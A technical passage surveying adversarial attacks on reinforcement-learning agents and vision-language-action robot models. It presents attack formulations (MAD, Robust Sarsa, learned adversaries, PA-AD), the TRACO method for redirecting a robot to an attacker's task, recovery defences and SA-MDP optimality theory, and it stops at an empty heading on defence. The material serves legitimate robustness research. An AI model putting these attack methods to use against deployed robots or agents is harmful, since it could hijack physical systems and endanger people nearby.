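If wrong actions cause harm by changing the state, some of the harm should remain when the observations become true again. Recent work has tested this on robots that run vision-language-action models. These large neural networks take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output arm movements. Developers train them largely to imitate demonstrations, not to maximise reward, but the robot still acts in the same loop as a reinforcement learning agent because each movement changes what its cameras record next.

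Mechanical faults provide a comparison without an attacker. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated robot arm for a number of steps, released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task. In another test the joint stayed locked, and a correction method that was given the identity of the faulty joint moved the hand as close as possible to the intended position at every step. The average success rate was 46.8% with the correction and 48.6% without it. Reducing the error at each step did not help, because the arm still drifted away from the movements the policy had learned.

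A joint fault shows that errors accumulate, but not whether an attacker's errors are worse than others. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attacking OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on two sets of ten simulated tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The attack placed a 50 × 50 pixel patch, about 5% of the image, in both of the robot's camera views. With the patch present throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal.

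Wu and colleagues then removed the patch partway through and let the same policy continue with clean images. The model plans its movements in chunks of eight steps, at 20 steps a second, so five chunks last two seconds. The researchers counted chunks from the onset of the attack, which they defined as the first of two consecutive chunks where the patch caused a larger change in the planned action than 95% of those a random patch produced. An episode counted as recoverable if the robot finished its task within the remaining steps.

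A lower recovery rate could have several explanations, and each control removes one of them.

- **Random patch.** A patch of the same size in the same place, filled with random pixels, hides the same part of the image. It tests whether the harm comes from blocking the view.
- **Matched error size.** Wu and colleagues measured how far the adversarial patch moved the planned action at each chunk, averaging the absolute change over the action's components. They then added an error of exactly that size to the actions of an unattacked robot, in a new random direction each time. This tests whether any error of that size would do the same harm.
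- **Fixed direction.** Here the error again had the matched size, but one random direction served for the whole episode. This tests whether the harm comes from pushing the same way all the time, so that errors don't cancel out.

All versions of an episode resumed at the same chunk, with the same number of steps left. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO-Long episodes that remained recoverable. Without disturbance, the figure was 100% throughout.

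| Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Fixed direction | Matched error size | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |

After two seconds, the patch had made nearly two thirds of the episodes unrecoverable, while errors of the same size in random directions had done so in only about a tenth. The last row is based on 69 episodes, but the gap of 50.7 percentage points between the patch and the fixed-direction control is too large to be chance (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). On LIBERO-Goal, the patch left 39.3% of episodes recoverable after five chunks, while the three controls left between 85% and 94%. The patch left a smaller share recoverable than the fixed-direction control on 19 of the 20 tasks, and the same share on the other.

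The comparison depends on resuming each episode from exactly the right state, because the loop can amplify small differences between two copies of an episode. Wu and colleagues found that the simulator's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the observation at the moment of resumption, and some variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. Leaving out the gripper command could change the first action by 0.148 on the model's normalised scale, and leaving out the fixture variables could change a pixel by up to 198 of 255 brightness levels. Wu and colleagues saved all these quantities and used only saved states from which an undisturbed replay gave the same actions, length and outcome as the original.

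It is still unclear why the adversarial errors did so much more harm. A constant direction does not seem to be enough, because most episodes recovered under the fixed-direction control, whose errors were even more constant than the patch's. On LIBERO-Long, the patch's consecutive errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. Plausibly, the harm depends on the direction of the errors relative to the task. A random direction seldom leads to serious trouble, whereas the patch's errors depend on what the robot sees. This would parallel, for actions, what Szegedy and colleagues found for pixels.

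"Beyond recovery" also has a limited meaning here. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps, so some robots might have finished with more time. The evidence comes from simulation, where Wu and colleagues digitally inserted one type of patch into the images. They repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which shares its main network with OpenVLA-OFT but produces its actions differently. After five chunks, 3% of 33 episodes were recoverable following the adversarial patch and 42% following a random one.

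Evidence from agents trained by reinforcement learning also suggests that timing matters. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents related to DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks, perturbing all frames, half of the episode or only scattered frames. Perturbations were especially harmful when they came early or often. Because these agents have a memory, an early attack can leave them with a false belief as well as in a bad position.

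### How quickly a defence has to act

A defence that detects the patch and removes it after two seconds would come too late for most of the LIBERO-Long episodes. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a recovery adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights that changes how the policy acts while the patch is still in view. They trained it on states reached one, two or five chunks after the patch appeared, keeping only those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it. On LIBERO-Long, 151 of 303 states met this condition. The adapter was given the patched image and trained to produce the original policy's action for the clean image.

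They tested the adapter on new patches, switching it on at a fixed time after onset. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same policy on ordinary demonstration images with patches pasted in. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task.

| Tasks and method | No defence | Switched on after 1 chunk (0.4 s) | Switched on after 5 chunks (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, recovery adapter | 7.7 | 47.4 | 20.5 |
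| LIBERO-Long, pasted patches | 7.7 | 48.7 | 21.8 |
| LIBERO-Goal, recovery adapter | 21.4 | 88.1 | 39.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal, pasted patches | 21.4 | 85.7 | 45.2 |

Training on states that the attack produced had no clear advantage over pasting patches into ordinary images. Each run covered only 26 or 28 episodes, so small differences between the methods mean little. Delay had a much larger effect, since waiting another 1.6 seconds roughly halved the success of both methods.

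## How does an attacker plan over a whole episode?

An attacker can plan over a whole episode by treating the agent as part of the environment. Once the agent's policy is fixed, choosing false observations becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. The attacker can then be trained with reinforcement learning. Simpler attacks look only one step ahead and differ in what they try to achieve in that step.

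### Attacks that look one step ahead

The simplest aim is to change the agent's action as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues call this the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. They designed it for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the torque at each joint. PPO trains such a robot to compute an average action μ(s) and to add random noise with a fixed covariance Σ. With o standing for the false observation, the attack looks for the o in B(s) that maximises

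(μ(o) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o) − μ(s))

This is the squared distance between the two average actions, relative to the policy's noise. At o = s both the distance and its gradient are zero, so a gradient search that starts at the true observation stays there. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to each gradient step. MAD requires only the policy, but it does not measure whether the new action is worse than the old one.

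A critic-based attack aims for the action with the lowest action-value instead. Many training algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates values, and the attacker can borrow it to find the o in B(s) that minimises

Q(s, π(o))

where π(o) is the action the agent takes when it sees o. The action depends on the false observation, but its consequences depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original version of this attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues published in 2018, used the false observation in both places. The attack became more successful once they had corrected this.

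PPO's critic estimates only V, and the false observation o with the lowest V(o) is not necessarily the most harmful, because V(o) is the return the agent could expect if it really were in o. Suppose an agent walks right along a corridor to square 6, where it turns up through a door and receives a reward of 1. Above square 5 is a pit, where the reward is −1. With γ = 0.9, V is 0.81 in square 4, 0.9 in square 5 and 1 in square 6. The agent is in square 5, and the attacker can report a position that is wrong by one square. Minimising V means reporting square 4, and the agent walks right, as it should. The attacker can do harm only by reporting square 6, which has the highest value of the three, because the agent then turns up into the pit.

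Robust Sarsa, also by Zhang and colleagues, gets round the missing Q by learning one. The attacker watches the fixed policy act and trains a new network on what it sees, minimising

(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² + λ max (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))²

where the maximum runs over actions b close to a, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The squared error on the left teaches the network to predict the agent's return. The penalty on the right stops Q from changing sharply between nearly identical actions. Such jumps don't reflect real differences in value, and they would send the attacker's gradient search in a useless direction.

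The attacker's aim made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests on PPO agents. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 when the attacker minimised V, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa. On Humanoid, a more complex robot, minimising V did not lower the score of 5,271, while MAD cut it to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa to 1,036.

### Why the lowest action-value can be the wrong target

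Q(s, a) assumes that the agent sees true observations from the next step onwards, so even a perfect Q gives the wrong values if the attack continues. An attacker who can attack at every step needs to know how much an action will reduce the agent's return when later attacks are included.

An agent at a fork in the road can cross a bridge for a return of 10 or take a detour for a return of 8, so it normally crosses the bridge. False observations can make it fall off the bridge, for a return of −10, but can only delay it on the detour, for a return of 7. A critic-based attacker compares the returns without an attack, 10 and 8, and sends the agent on the detour, where the agent earns 7. An attacker that plans ahead compares the returns under attack, −10 and 7, so it shows the agent the truth at the fork and falsifies its observations on the bridge.

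*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) describes gradient attacks based on the unattacked policy as a first-order approximation of the optimal attack. It shows that the attacker should use the action-values of the policy under attack, but those values depend on the attack the attacker is trying to find. Any agent in an MDP faces the same circularity, because the value of an action now depends on how well the agent will act later. The Bellman equation resolves this circularity.

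### The attacker's own Markov decision process

Russo and Proutiere showed that the attacker's problem is itself an MDP if the agent's policy π stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for SA-MDPs in 2020. The attacker's MDP has the following parts.

- **States.** These are the true states s of the environment, which the attacker sees.
- **Actions.** In state s the attacker's actions are the false observations o in B(s).
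- **Transitions.** The agent draws an action from π(· | o), and the environment responds from the true state, so the chance of reaching s′ is

p_att(s′ | s, o) = Σ π(a | o) p(s′ | s, a)

- **Reward.** The attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward, on average −Σ π(a | o) r(s, a).

Both sums run over the agent's actions a. The agent no longer appears as a separate decision-maker, because its policy is now part of the transition probabilities.

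Let W(s) be the agent's expected return from s under the worst possible attack. It satisfies the Bellman equation

W(s) = min Σ π(a | o) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′)]

where the minimum runs over the false observations o in B(s). The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over the agent's actions, whereas this one has a minimum over what the agent sees. The value on the right is W(s′), not V(s′), so the equation counts the damage from later attacks. At the fork, it gives the minimum of −10 and 7.

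If the environment is small and known, the attacker can solve the equation by starting from any guess for W and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds reduce it to below 1% of its initial size.

The attacker also never needs to randomise. If it chooses randomly between false observations, the agent's expected return is a weighted average of the returns under each one, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Picking the worst observation for the agent in each state is therefore optimal, and the agent can't learn to exploit the predictability because its policy is fixed. This follows from the standard result that every finite, discounted MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, applied here to the attacker's MDP.

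### Attacks on states, actions and rewards

McMahan and colleagues extended the construction to all four points at which an attacker can intervene. They split each time step into four sub-steps, one for each decision the attacker may make. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the step, starting with the environment's state and adding the observation, the agent's action and the reward in turn. At each sub-step, the attacker replaces the latest item with one from the feasible set. Leaving only the true item in that set rules out the corresponding kind of attack.

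The discount factor also has to change. If each of the four sub-steps were discounted by γ = 0.99, a whole step would be discounted by 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and the attacker would give too little weight to future rewards. McMahan and colleagues therefore discount each sub-step by γ^(1/4), so that a whole step is discounted by γ.

The enlarged MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, as long as there are finitely many possible rewards. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. The method also works for agents that remember a limited part of the past, if the attacker's state includes the same history.

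McMahan and colleagues compared optimal attacks in a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the other while avoiding lava. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could intervene only in two regions at the edges. The agent's return was 3 without an attack, −100 under the optimal observation attack and −160 under the optimal action attack. An attacker who could move the agent itself reduced the return only to 0, because the agent still saw where it was and left the lava immediately.

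### Learning the attack by trial and error

In most environments, the attacker can't compute an exact solution because the environment is too large or the attacker doesn't know its transition probabilities. The attacker can learn an attack policy instead. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the adversary by repeating four steps.

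1. The adversary receives the true state s and proposes a perturbation Δ.
2. The software clips s + Δ so that it lies within B(s), and shows the result to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the environment produces a reward r and a new state.
4. The adversary receives −r as its own reward, and PPO adjusts its network to collect more.

The adversary doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients, because PPO learns from rewards alone and treats the agent as a black box. But training the adversary requires the true state, the agent's rewards and many episodes, which an attacker can usually get only by running a copy of the agent in a simulator.

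Russo and Proutiere had already trained such attackers on small tasks. In MountainCar, an agent has to get a car up a hill and loses a point for every step it takes. The agent averaged −103 without an attack. With ε = 0.05, it averaged −135 under a gradient attack and −163 under a learned one. When the learned attacker also used the policy's gradient to guide its exploration during training, the score fell to −174. So knowing the weights helps, even though the method doesn't require it.

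For Pong, four numbers represented the image, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle. At each step the attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker cut a DQN's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. This attack avoids two of the practical objections to Huang and colleagues' method, since it changes only the newest frame and uses brightness levels that an ordinary image file can store.

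Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested PPO agents controlling four simulated robots, which earn most of their reward by moving forward. The observations were lists of joint angles, speeds and similar measurements, not images. The table shows average scores over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
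| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The scores are negative because the learned adversary made Ant and HalfCheetah run in the wrong direction, whereas Robust Sarsa made them stop moving. Running backwards takes a long series of coordinated movements, so it is a plausible result of planning. Planning added much less on Hopper and Walker2d.

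The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most damaging one, but they tried only 30 settings for Robust Sarsa. This difference in tuning could explain part of the small gap on Hopper, but it could hardly explain the reversal on Ant.

A test without neural networks suggests that the weakness doesn't come only from fragile image or sensor processing. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy, assuming true observations, for a small grid with a goal and several traps. The attacker could report any of the four neighbouring squares instead of the agent's true one. With these errors of at most one square, an optimal attacker made the agent step into a trap repeatedly and never reach the goal.

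### Choosing the action before the observation

A learned adversary that outputs the perturbation directly has difficulty with images because it must learn by trial and error how to change each of the 28,224 input values of a typical Atari agent. But the agent has at most 18 actions, and if it has no memory, two false images that produce the same action do the same harm.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used this to divide the task in two. Its method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), has a director that decides how to change the agent's action and an actor that finds a false observation to cause that change. Only the director learns by reinforcement learning. The actor uses the agent's gradients, much as FGSM does, so the attacker needs the agent's weights.

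Against an agent that always takes its preferred action, the director simply names a target action t. The actor then looks for the o in B(s) that maximises

π(t | o) − max π(a | o)

where the maximum runs over all other actions. If the result is positive, the agent takes action t. For robots with continuous actions, the actor instead brings the agent's action as close as possible to the target.

When the agent chooses at random, the director specifies a direction, meaning which action probabilities should rise and which should fall, and the actor pushes them as far in that direction as B(s) allows. Pushing to the limit doesn't weaken the attack because, with everything else held constant, the return from a state is a sum of the action-values weighted by their probabilities. If a small move in some direction lowers the return, a larger move in the same direction lowers it further. Sun and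 colleagues proved that an optimal attack always exists among these extreme changes, and that the best director finds it if the actor solves its part exactly.

One experiment compared PA-AD with other attacks on DQN agents in Atari games. The learned adversary that output pixels directly trained for the same number of steps as PA-AD. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Make the preferred action less likely | Lowest Q | Learned adversary, pixels | PA-AD |
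|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |

The adversary that set pixel values directly had the right long-term objective but did almost no damage, less even than attacks that look only one step ahead. The problem was too large for it to learn to solve in the training time available. An attacker therefore needs both a long-term objective and a search small enough to succeed. All the budgets in these tests were below 0.001, so these perturbations would also be lost in an ordinary image file.

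On the simulated robots, where observations are much smaller, the two methods were closer. PA-AD lowered Ant's score to −2,580, compared with −872 for the learned adversary. On HalfCheetah the learned adversary did better, lowering the score to −660 compared with PA-AD's −356. Ant's observation has 111 numbers and HalfCheetah's has 17, which fits the idea that PA-AD helps most when there is more to search.

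### How close learned attackers come to the worst case

The theorems describe an optimal attacker, but a trained neural network only approximates one. The agent's return under any tested attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case return. If the strongest tested attack leaves the agent with 1,000 points, the worst case may be 1,000 or lower.

Zhang and colleagues' own results show that a learned adversary can fall short of an optimal one. One of their PPO agents for Walker2d, which had a memory, scored 1,523 under the best learned adversary and 1,259 under Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan for later attacks. An optimal adversary would have reduced the score at least as much as Robust Sarsa did, apart from sampling error.

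Later attacks have also lowered the bounds considerably. An Ant agent trained to resist attacks still scored 2,511 under the learned adversary, which had been the strongest attack available. When Sun and colleagues used PA-AD on the same agent with the same budget, the score fell to −1,296, which showed that the earlier attack had understated the agent's vulnerability.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested the same attacks on newly trained agents without any defence.

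| Robot | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The strongest attack on every robot was one that plans, but it was not the same attack each time. On Hopper, PA-AD did less damage than Robust Sarsa, even though PA-AD's formulation is optimal in theory. If PA-AD had been the only test, the Hopper agent would have scored 823 points, about ten times its score under the other learned adversary. The sensible practice is to run several kinds of attack and report the lowest score, though this is still only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score.

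### Closed-loop attacks on robots

Attackers of vision-language-action models face the same feedback between attack and state. The attacker often wants the robot to do a different task from the one the user requested, such as turning on a stove instead of moving an object. The attacker usually records the robot doing this other task, then looks for a perturbation that makes the model produce the recorded actions from the recorded images. But the perturbation also changes where the robot goes, and once the robot leaves the recorded path, the recorded actions may no longer be right for the attacker's task.

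*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACO, a method that updates the target actions as the perturbation changes. TRACO runs the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and saves the states it reaches. For selected states, it gives the model the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the model's output as the new target action. It then adjusts the perturbation so that the model produces these actions under the user's instruction, and repeats the process.

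TRACO also selects which states to optimise the perturbation for. It compares the path of the robot's hand with a successful run of the attacker's task and finds the last checkpoint the hand reached before it strayed too far (more than 4 centimetres in one set of simulated tasks). Half of the objective covers this point, where progress stops, and the other half covers the earlier checkpoints. The same perturbation applies at every step, so without the second half, a change that helps the robot place an object might spoil its grasp.

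Ye and colleagues tested five models on simulated tasks, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. On the layouts used to build the attack, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2% of runs with TRACO and in 46.9% with fixed targets. On new layouts, the figures were 75.9% and 43.2%. For one model, they also added the two parts of the method in turn. On the original layouts, fixed targets succeeded in 43.6% of runs, updating the targets raised this to 58.4%, and adding the choice of states raised it to 89.2%. Including saved states from earlier rounds made the attack less successful, presumably because the robot no longer visited those states.

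Like a learned adversary in the attacker's MDP, TRACO improves its attack on the states that the attack itself causes. It differs from a learned adversary in that it doesn't estimate returns, needs the model's gradients, and produces one perturbation that stays the same throughout the episode. It also relies on the model being able to continue the attacker's task from wherever the attack has taken the robot.

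The benefit was much smaller for patches that covered about 3.5% of the image. Average success rose from 46.6% to 53.5% on the original layouts, though it fell for one of the five models. Ye and colleagues also printed patches and placed them on the wall near a real robot arm instructed to pick up a toy bee. The arm picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch made from fixed targets. With so few trials, this difference could easily be due to chance.

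## Is there a best policy when observations may be false?

A best policy exists if the false observations are random or if an adversary produces them by a fixed rule, though the policy usually needs memory. If the adversary adapts its rule to the agent's policy, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state.

A simplified version of Pong shows why. The ball is heading for the upper or lower half of the agent's side, each with probability 0.5. The agent receives two reports of where the ball is going and then chooses a half.

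### Random noise

Suppose each report is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other. After two reports of "upper", the probability that the ball is going to the upper half is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

so the agent should go up. This is a small POMDP. In general, an agent with belief b that takes action a and then observes o updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

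The sum runs over the previous states s, and Z(o | s′) is the chance of observing o in state s′. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The belief holds all the information about the current state that past observations and actions provide. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. If the POMDP has finitely many states, actions and observations, and a discount factor below 1, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting belief. That policy generally needs memory, because the same observation can lead to different beliefs after different histories.

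Memory helps against noise because independent errors partly cancel out. If a parked car's position readings each have a standard error of 5 metres, the average of 25 independent readings has a standard error of only 1 metre. An attacker who can shift each reading by 5 metres can shift them all in the same direction, leaving the average still 5 metres off.

Even without such averaging, noise does much less harm than an adversary with the same limit. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested uniform random noise and a learned adversary, both limited to ε, on simulated robots. The table shows the share of their natural return that the PPO agents lost under each. These agents had no memory and treated every observation as true. A loss above 100% means the return became negative.

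| Robot | Lost to random noise | Lost to the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 34% | 80% |
| Walker2d | 33% | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | 23% | 109% |
| Ant | 7% | 115% |

Ant was least affected by random noise but lost the most to the adversary, so a test with random noise does not even show which agents are most vulnerable to attack.

### An adversary with a fixed rule

Now suppose an adversary always reports the wrong half. An agent that still assumes the reports are 80% accurate will be 94% sure of the wrong answer after two reports. But an agent that knows the rule can do the opposite of what the reports suggest and be right every time.

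A fixed rule ν turns the agent's problem into a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues proved this for rules that depend only on the current state, by replacing Z(o | s) with ν(o | s). A best policy therefore exists, as it does for random noise, and it generally needs memory. Russo and Proutiere had already pointed out in 2019 that attacks make an agent's problem partially observable, and that deterministic policies without memory are inadequate for such problems.

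Memory can matter a great deal, as the small grid with traps mentioned earlier shows. An attacker who reported neighbouring squares kept a memoryless agent in that grid from ever reaching its target, although the agent's policy was exactly optimal for true observations.

Zhang and colleagues then kept this adversary fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, a program that computes near-optimal POMDP policies. SARSOP produced a finite-state controller with eight memory states. Each memory state prescribes an action, and the next observation determines which memory state follows. With only three bits of memory, the controller earned close to the full reward despite the attack.

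Memory can help because an agent's past limits where it can be now. If an agent in a corridor knows it was in square 4 and has just moved right, it must be in square 5, even if the attacker reports square 6. A memoryless policy would act on the false report.

This test used one small grid and kept the adversary that was optimal against the memoryless policy, not the controller. An attacker who knew the controller could compute a new attack on it, because the attacker's MDP can include the agent's memory. Memory also does not help much by itself. A PPO agent with a recurrent network but no special training still scored −513 on Ant under attack.

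### An adversary that responds to the policy

In the guessing game, an adversary that knows the agent's policy can lie if the agent trusts the reports and tell the truth if the agent inverts them. The agent's best guarantee is to be right half the time, by ignoring the reports and tossing a coin.

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues used an example with three states, S1, S2 and S3, to show what such an adversary does to the idea of a best policy. In each state the agent can stay or move, and moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 when it leaves S1, stays in S2 or stays in S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any state as any other. (The paper's appendix misprints some of the transitions, but these rules reproduce its values.)

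With true observations, the best policy leaves S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. The adversary can reduce this return to 0 by making the agent choose the wrong action in every state. It shows S1 as S2, so the agent stays, and shows S2 and S3 as S1, so the agent leaves.

The table gives the worst-case value of several memoryless policies from each starting state.

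| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

All but the first of these policies act the same way whatever the agent observes, so false observations can't affect them. Against any memoryless policy, the adversary can show S1 in every state, and the agent then always stays with the probability q that its policy prescribes for S1. In the worst case, the policy therefore does no better in any state than the rule "stay with probability q". Comparing these rules is enough to find the best policy.

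Randomising helps because the agent has to use one rule in states that call for different actions. It needs to move to leave S1 but should stay once it reaches S2. If it stays with probability 0.9, it leaves S1 after ten steps on average and then spends most of its time earning rewards in S2 and S3. A deterministic policy can't do both. Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay for some observations and move for others, and the adversary can reduce all six to zero. The other two, always moving and always staying, are worse than a fair coin when the agent starts in S1. In an ordinary MDP, randomising never helps, because the agent knows which state it is in.

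The same table shows why no memoryless policy is best in every state. To earn the maximum of 100 from S2, the agent must never move, and then it earns nothing from S1. The best memoryless policy from S1 is to stay with a probability q of about 0.9, which earns only 65.9 from S2. Adding up the Bellman equations shows that the values of the three states always total 100(1 + q), so staying more often raises the total, but raising q above about 0.9 lowers the value of S1.

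There may be no policy that is best from every state at once. But any finite SA-MDP has a best memoryless policy for a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution over starting states, because the worst-case return changes continuously with the policy's probabilities. For an agent that always starts in S1, the best policy is to stay with a probability of about 0.9. If all three starting states are equally likely, the best policy is to always stay, which gives an average return of 66.7.

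Zhang and colleagues suggested giving the agent memory, but in this example the value of memory depends on whether the agent knows where it starts. An agent that knows it starts in S1 can ignore all observations, move once and then stay, which earns the full 100. If it doesn't know where it starts, memory alone doesn't produce a policy that is best everywhere. The adversary can make every observation identical, so the agent's actions can't depend on where it started. To earn 100 from S2 it must always stay, which earns nothing from S1.

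Such an agent would do much better if it could see its true rewards. It could stay for one step. If it earned nothing, it could conclude that it was in S1, move once and then stay. This would guarantee 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states.

### When perturbations don't change the right action

The adversary in this example is very powerful, since it can present a state in which the agent should move as one in which it should stay. Most image attacks are meant to be too faint for a person to notice, and a faint pattern over the screen doesn't change where the paddle ought to go. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, therefore assumed that perturbations never change the right action, and proved that a best policy then exists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement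 Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, turned the assumption into a limit on the adversary. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state s as

B*(s) = {s′ in B(s) : the actions that maximise Q*(s′, a) are those that maximise Q*(s, a)}

An SA-MDP whose adversary must choose from B*(s) is an intrinsic SA-MDP. In it, the ordinary optimal policy, computed as if there were no attack, is also the best policy under attack from every starting state. When the adversary shows s′ from B*(s), the policy takes an action that is optimal in s′ and therefore also in s, so the attack does not reduce its expected return. No other policy can do better in the worst case, because the adversary could leave the observations unchanged, and then no policy has a higher expected return than the ordinary optimal policy.

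The premise fails in both examples above. In the three-state example, B(s) contains all three states, but the intrinsic neighbourhood of S1 contains only S1, and those of S2 and S3 each contain both S2 and S3 but not S1. An adversary limited to these sets could do no harm, because the agent stays even if it confuses S2 with S3. The premise must also fail in the grid, because otherwise the exact policy would have kept its reward. The best move often differs between neighbouring squares, for instance at a corner or beside a trap.

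Li and colleagues argue that such cases are rare when the state space is continuous. They prove that every state where B(s) and B*(s) differ lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps. Q* has no jumps in smooth environments, and they estimate that the exceptional states fill a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

That estimate fits isolated points, but ties usually form boundaries. If Q* is continuous and "up" is the only best action in one region and "down" in the next, the two must tie somewhere on every path between them. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the points within ε of a straight boundary across the square fill about 2% of the area, whereas those within ε of a single point fill at most 0.04%. An agent may also spend a much larger share of its time near a boundary than that region's share of the volume. In Pong, a paddle that follows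 the ball hovers around the position where the best action changes from "up" to "down".

Continuity also limits the damage near a boundary, however, because two actions that nearly tie are worth nearly the same. Suppose that Q*(s, a) changes by at most L times the distance between states. An agent that acts optimally for a state within ε of the true one loses at most 2Lε in that step, and by the performance difference lemma at most

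2Lε / (1 − γ)

over the whole episode. With γ = 0.99 this is 200Lε. An exactly optimal policy is therefore in serious danger only where the value of an action changes sharply over a short distance, as it does at the edge of a cliff.

Even if the ordinary optimum is robust to faint perturbations, ordinary DQN agents are very fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that training leaves in the network's estimate of Q*, because standard methods reduce the average error instead of the largest one. For example, an estimate could be badly wrong on intervals of width 0.0001, spaced 0.01 apart. It would be wrong for only 1% of states, but every state would lie within about 0.005 of a bad interval, so an attacker with ε = 0.01 could always reach one. Li and colleagues proved that in some environments, an estimate with an arbitrarily small average error can leave almost every state open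 to such an attack. In the same environments, an estimate whose largest error is small leaves only the states close to a boundary exposed.

They also trained agents with an objective designed to reduce the largest error. In four Atari games, the agents' returns with and without a ten-step gradient attack were almost the same throughout training. This supports the premise for faint image perturbations, but not for the false ball that Huang and colleagues painted on the Pong screen, which does change which action is right for the picture.

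Even if such a policy exists, training may not find it. In their later work on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary. On Ant, adversarial training raised the worst attacked return from −3,107 to 1,648 but lowered the natural return from 5,381 to 1,709. If the two optima coincide, some policy does at least as well as both agents on both measures, but neither method found it. Li and colleagues attribute the low natural return to the strong adversary, which creates many robust but mediocre policies that small changes can't improve, so training gets stuck on one of them. They found the same problem in an intrinsic SA-MDP with only two states and two actions, where an exact solution is easy.

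### Defence as a leader-follower game

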